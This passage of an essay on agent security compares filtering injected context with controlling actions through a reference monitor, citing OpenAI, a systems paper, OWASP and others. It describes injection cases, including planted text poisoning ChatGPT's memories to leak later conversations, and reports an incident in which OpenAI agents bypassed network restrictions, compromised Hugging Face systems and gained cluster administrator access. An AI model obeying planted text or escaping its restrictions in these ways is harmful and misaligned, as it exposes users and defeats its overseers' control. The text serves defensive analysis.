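Three months later, OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) put more weight on limiting the damage. It argues that a filter on incoming text faces "the same very difficult problem as detecting a lie", and that the filter often lacks the necessary context. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker whom some customers will deceive. The employer expects this, and its software limits how much the worker can refund.

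ChatGPT has a safeguard of this kind called Safe Url, which detects when the assistant is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation, and either asks the user to confirm or blocks the transmission. OpenAI says most known attacks of this type fail earlier because the model refuses, and Safe Url is meant to catch the rest. Although Safe Url acts on a transmission, it needs the conversational context to determine what the assistant learned there.

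Models have since become more resistant. OpenAI reported accuracy above 97% on several benchmarks of attacks through developer tools and web browsing, according to The Hacker News (2026). TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks through tools and outside content still succeeded more often than direct ones. This progress is compatible with OpenAI's forecast, which also covers attacks not yet devised.

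The evidence about Anthropic and Google is less direct. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Code combines a model's assessment of each action with permission rules and an optional sandbox, which restricts what programs can reach. This design avoids relying on the model alone, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic expects injection to be eliminated. Google researchers contributed to the same paper, which conjectures that persistent attackers will always evade defences that depend on a model to separate instructions from data. This is the researchers' view, not Google's policy.

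### The case for controlling actions

The systems paper also makes the best-developed case against calling context the hardest layer. Its contributors, from Google, NVIDIA, three universities and two other organisations, argue that an application should treat its model as an operating system treats an unknown program. A separate component, called a reference monitor, checks every attempt to read a file, run a command, use the network or change stored data. The monitor applies a policy that outside text cannot loosen.

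The researchers count no security violation if the monitor blocks a forbidden action in time, even if an attacker has completely fooled the model. The monitor can stop an agent from sending a secret file to a stranger without identifying the cause, whether that is planted text, an ordinary mistake or a model with aims of its own. Developers can also inspect the rules, and removing a permission never allows anything the old rules prohibited.

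In OWASP's announcement of its 2026 list, the list's founder, Steve Wilson, calls for enforceable controls on what AI systems can access, decide and do, on the assumption that these systems will sometimes be fooled. Michael Bargury of Zenity wants companies to limit what a fooled agent can reach, and Rick Caccia of WitnessAI says the security question has moved from what a model can say to what a system can do. Zenity and WitnessAI have a commercial interest in the subject because they sell AI security, but the NCSC, which has no product to sell, gives much the same advice.

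The researchers support their position with eleven published attacks on real products. In one, text from an untrusted document or website entered ChatGPT's saved memories and caused the app to send the user's later conversations to an attacker. Two restrictions that require no judgement about the conversation could have prevented this. One would stop outside text from changing trusted memories, and the other would stop the app from contacting arbitrary servers.

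The researchers made this analysis in hindsight, and nobody rebuilt the products to test whether the restrictions would have worked or what drawbacks they would have had. The researchers also classify all eleven attacks as failures of secure information flow, in which data reaches a place it should not. Preventing such failures in general requires a record of where data came from, as in the label-based designs. The monitor can avoid interpreting the conversation, but it still depends on part of the conversation's history.

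Controlling every action is difficult too. The researchers discuss a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents were working on internal evaluations with some safeguards disabled. The agents got around network restrictions through a shared service for downloading software packages, then compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. No outside attacker directed them. The researchers attribute the incident to incomplete enforcement, since the shared service could make requests that the agents could not make directly. This explanation defends the principle of controlling actions, but the incident also suggests that even a leading developer can fail to cover every route to an action.

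### Where the history still matters

The systems argument is weakest for products that only produce text. The researchers limit their position to actions and exclude problems such as false or deceptive replies. When a chatbot answers someone in crisis, there is no later tool call to block. A monitor could treat displaying the reply as an action, but it would lose the advantage that Amer and colleagues found in checking actions and would often need to know what the person said earlier.

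A permitted action can also be wrong. Sotiropoulos describes agents using legitimate tools in sequences that are harmful but remain "in policy". Microsoft, which sells tools for building and managing agents, warns that a system can be "working as designed" while taking steps a person would be unlikely to approve.

Suppose a user tells an AI travel agent to book any flight under $400, then sends a second message telling it to wait for news about a visa. The agent books a $350 flight before any news arrives. It has used the right tool, for the right traveller, within the price limit, and the booking is a breach only because of the second message.

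Defenders of the systems view can reply that the application should have turned that message into a rule, a translation the paper treats as an unsolved research problem. The formal rule is correct only if it matches the message's meaning for every decision in every situation the agent could reach. No automatic check can establish this with certainty because ordinary language is ambiguous. The user's message doesn't specify whether the agent may place a free hold on a seat, or whether a rejected visa counts as news. A language model could write the rule, but the researchers consider that unsatisfactory without a way to verify the result.

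Translation therefore moves the judgement about the conversation to an earlier step. This can still be a large improvement, because the translator can be limited to the user's own messages, which keeps out planted documents, and the user can inspect the rule before it takes effect. Translation gives less protection when the user is hostile, or when compaction has inserted a model's summary as a user message, as Fei and colleagues found in two coding agents.

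Asking a person to approve the action doesn't remove the dependence on context either. In another of Sotiropoulos's examples, an assistant tells a finance worker that a supplier payment is safe because it has checked the policy requirements. A poisoned memory has influenced that check, and the worker approves a fraudulent payment. Here too, looking up the supplier in the company's list would be a better safeguard.

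How much this matters depends on whether the operator can limit the loss without knowing which decisions were wrong. If a shop caps goodwill refunds at $50 per customer and 200 customers deceive its agent, it loses at most $10,000. The shop may accept that loss without finding out who lied. An operator can't cap the harm from a chatbot's unsafe advice to someone in crisis this way, because a single reply can do irreversible damage.
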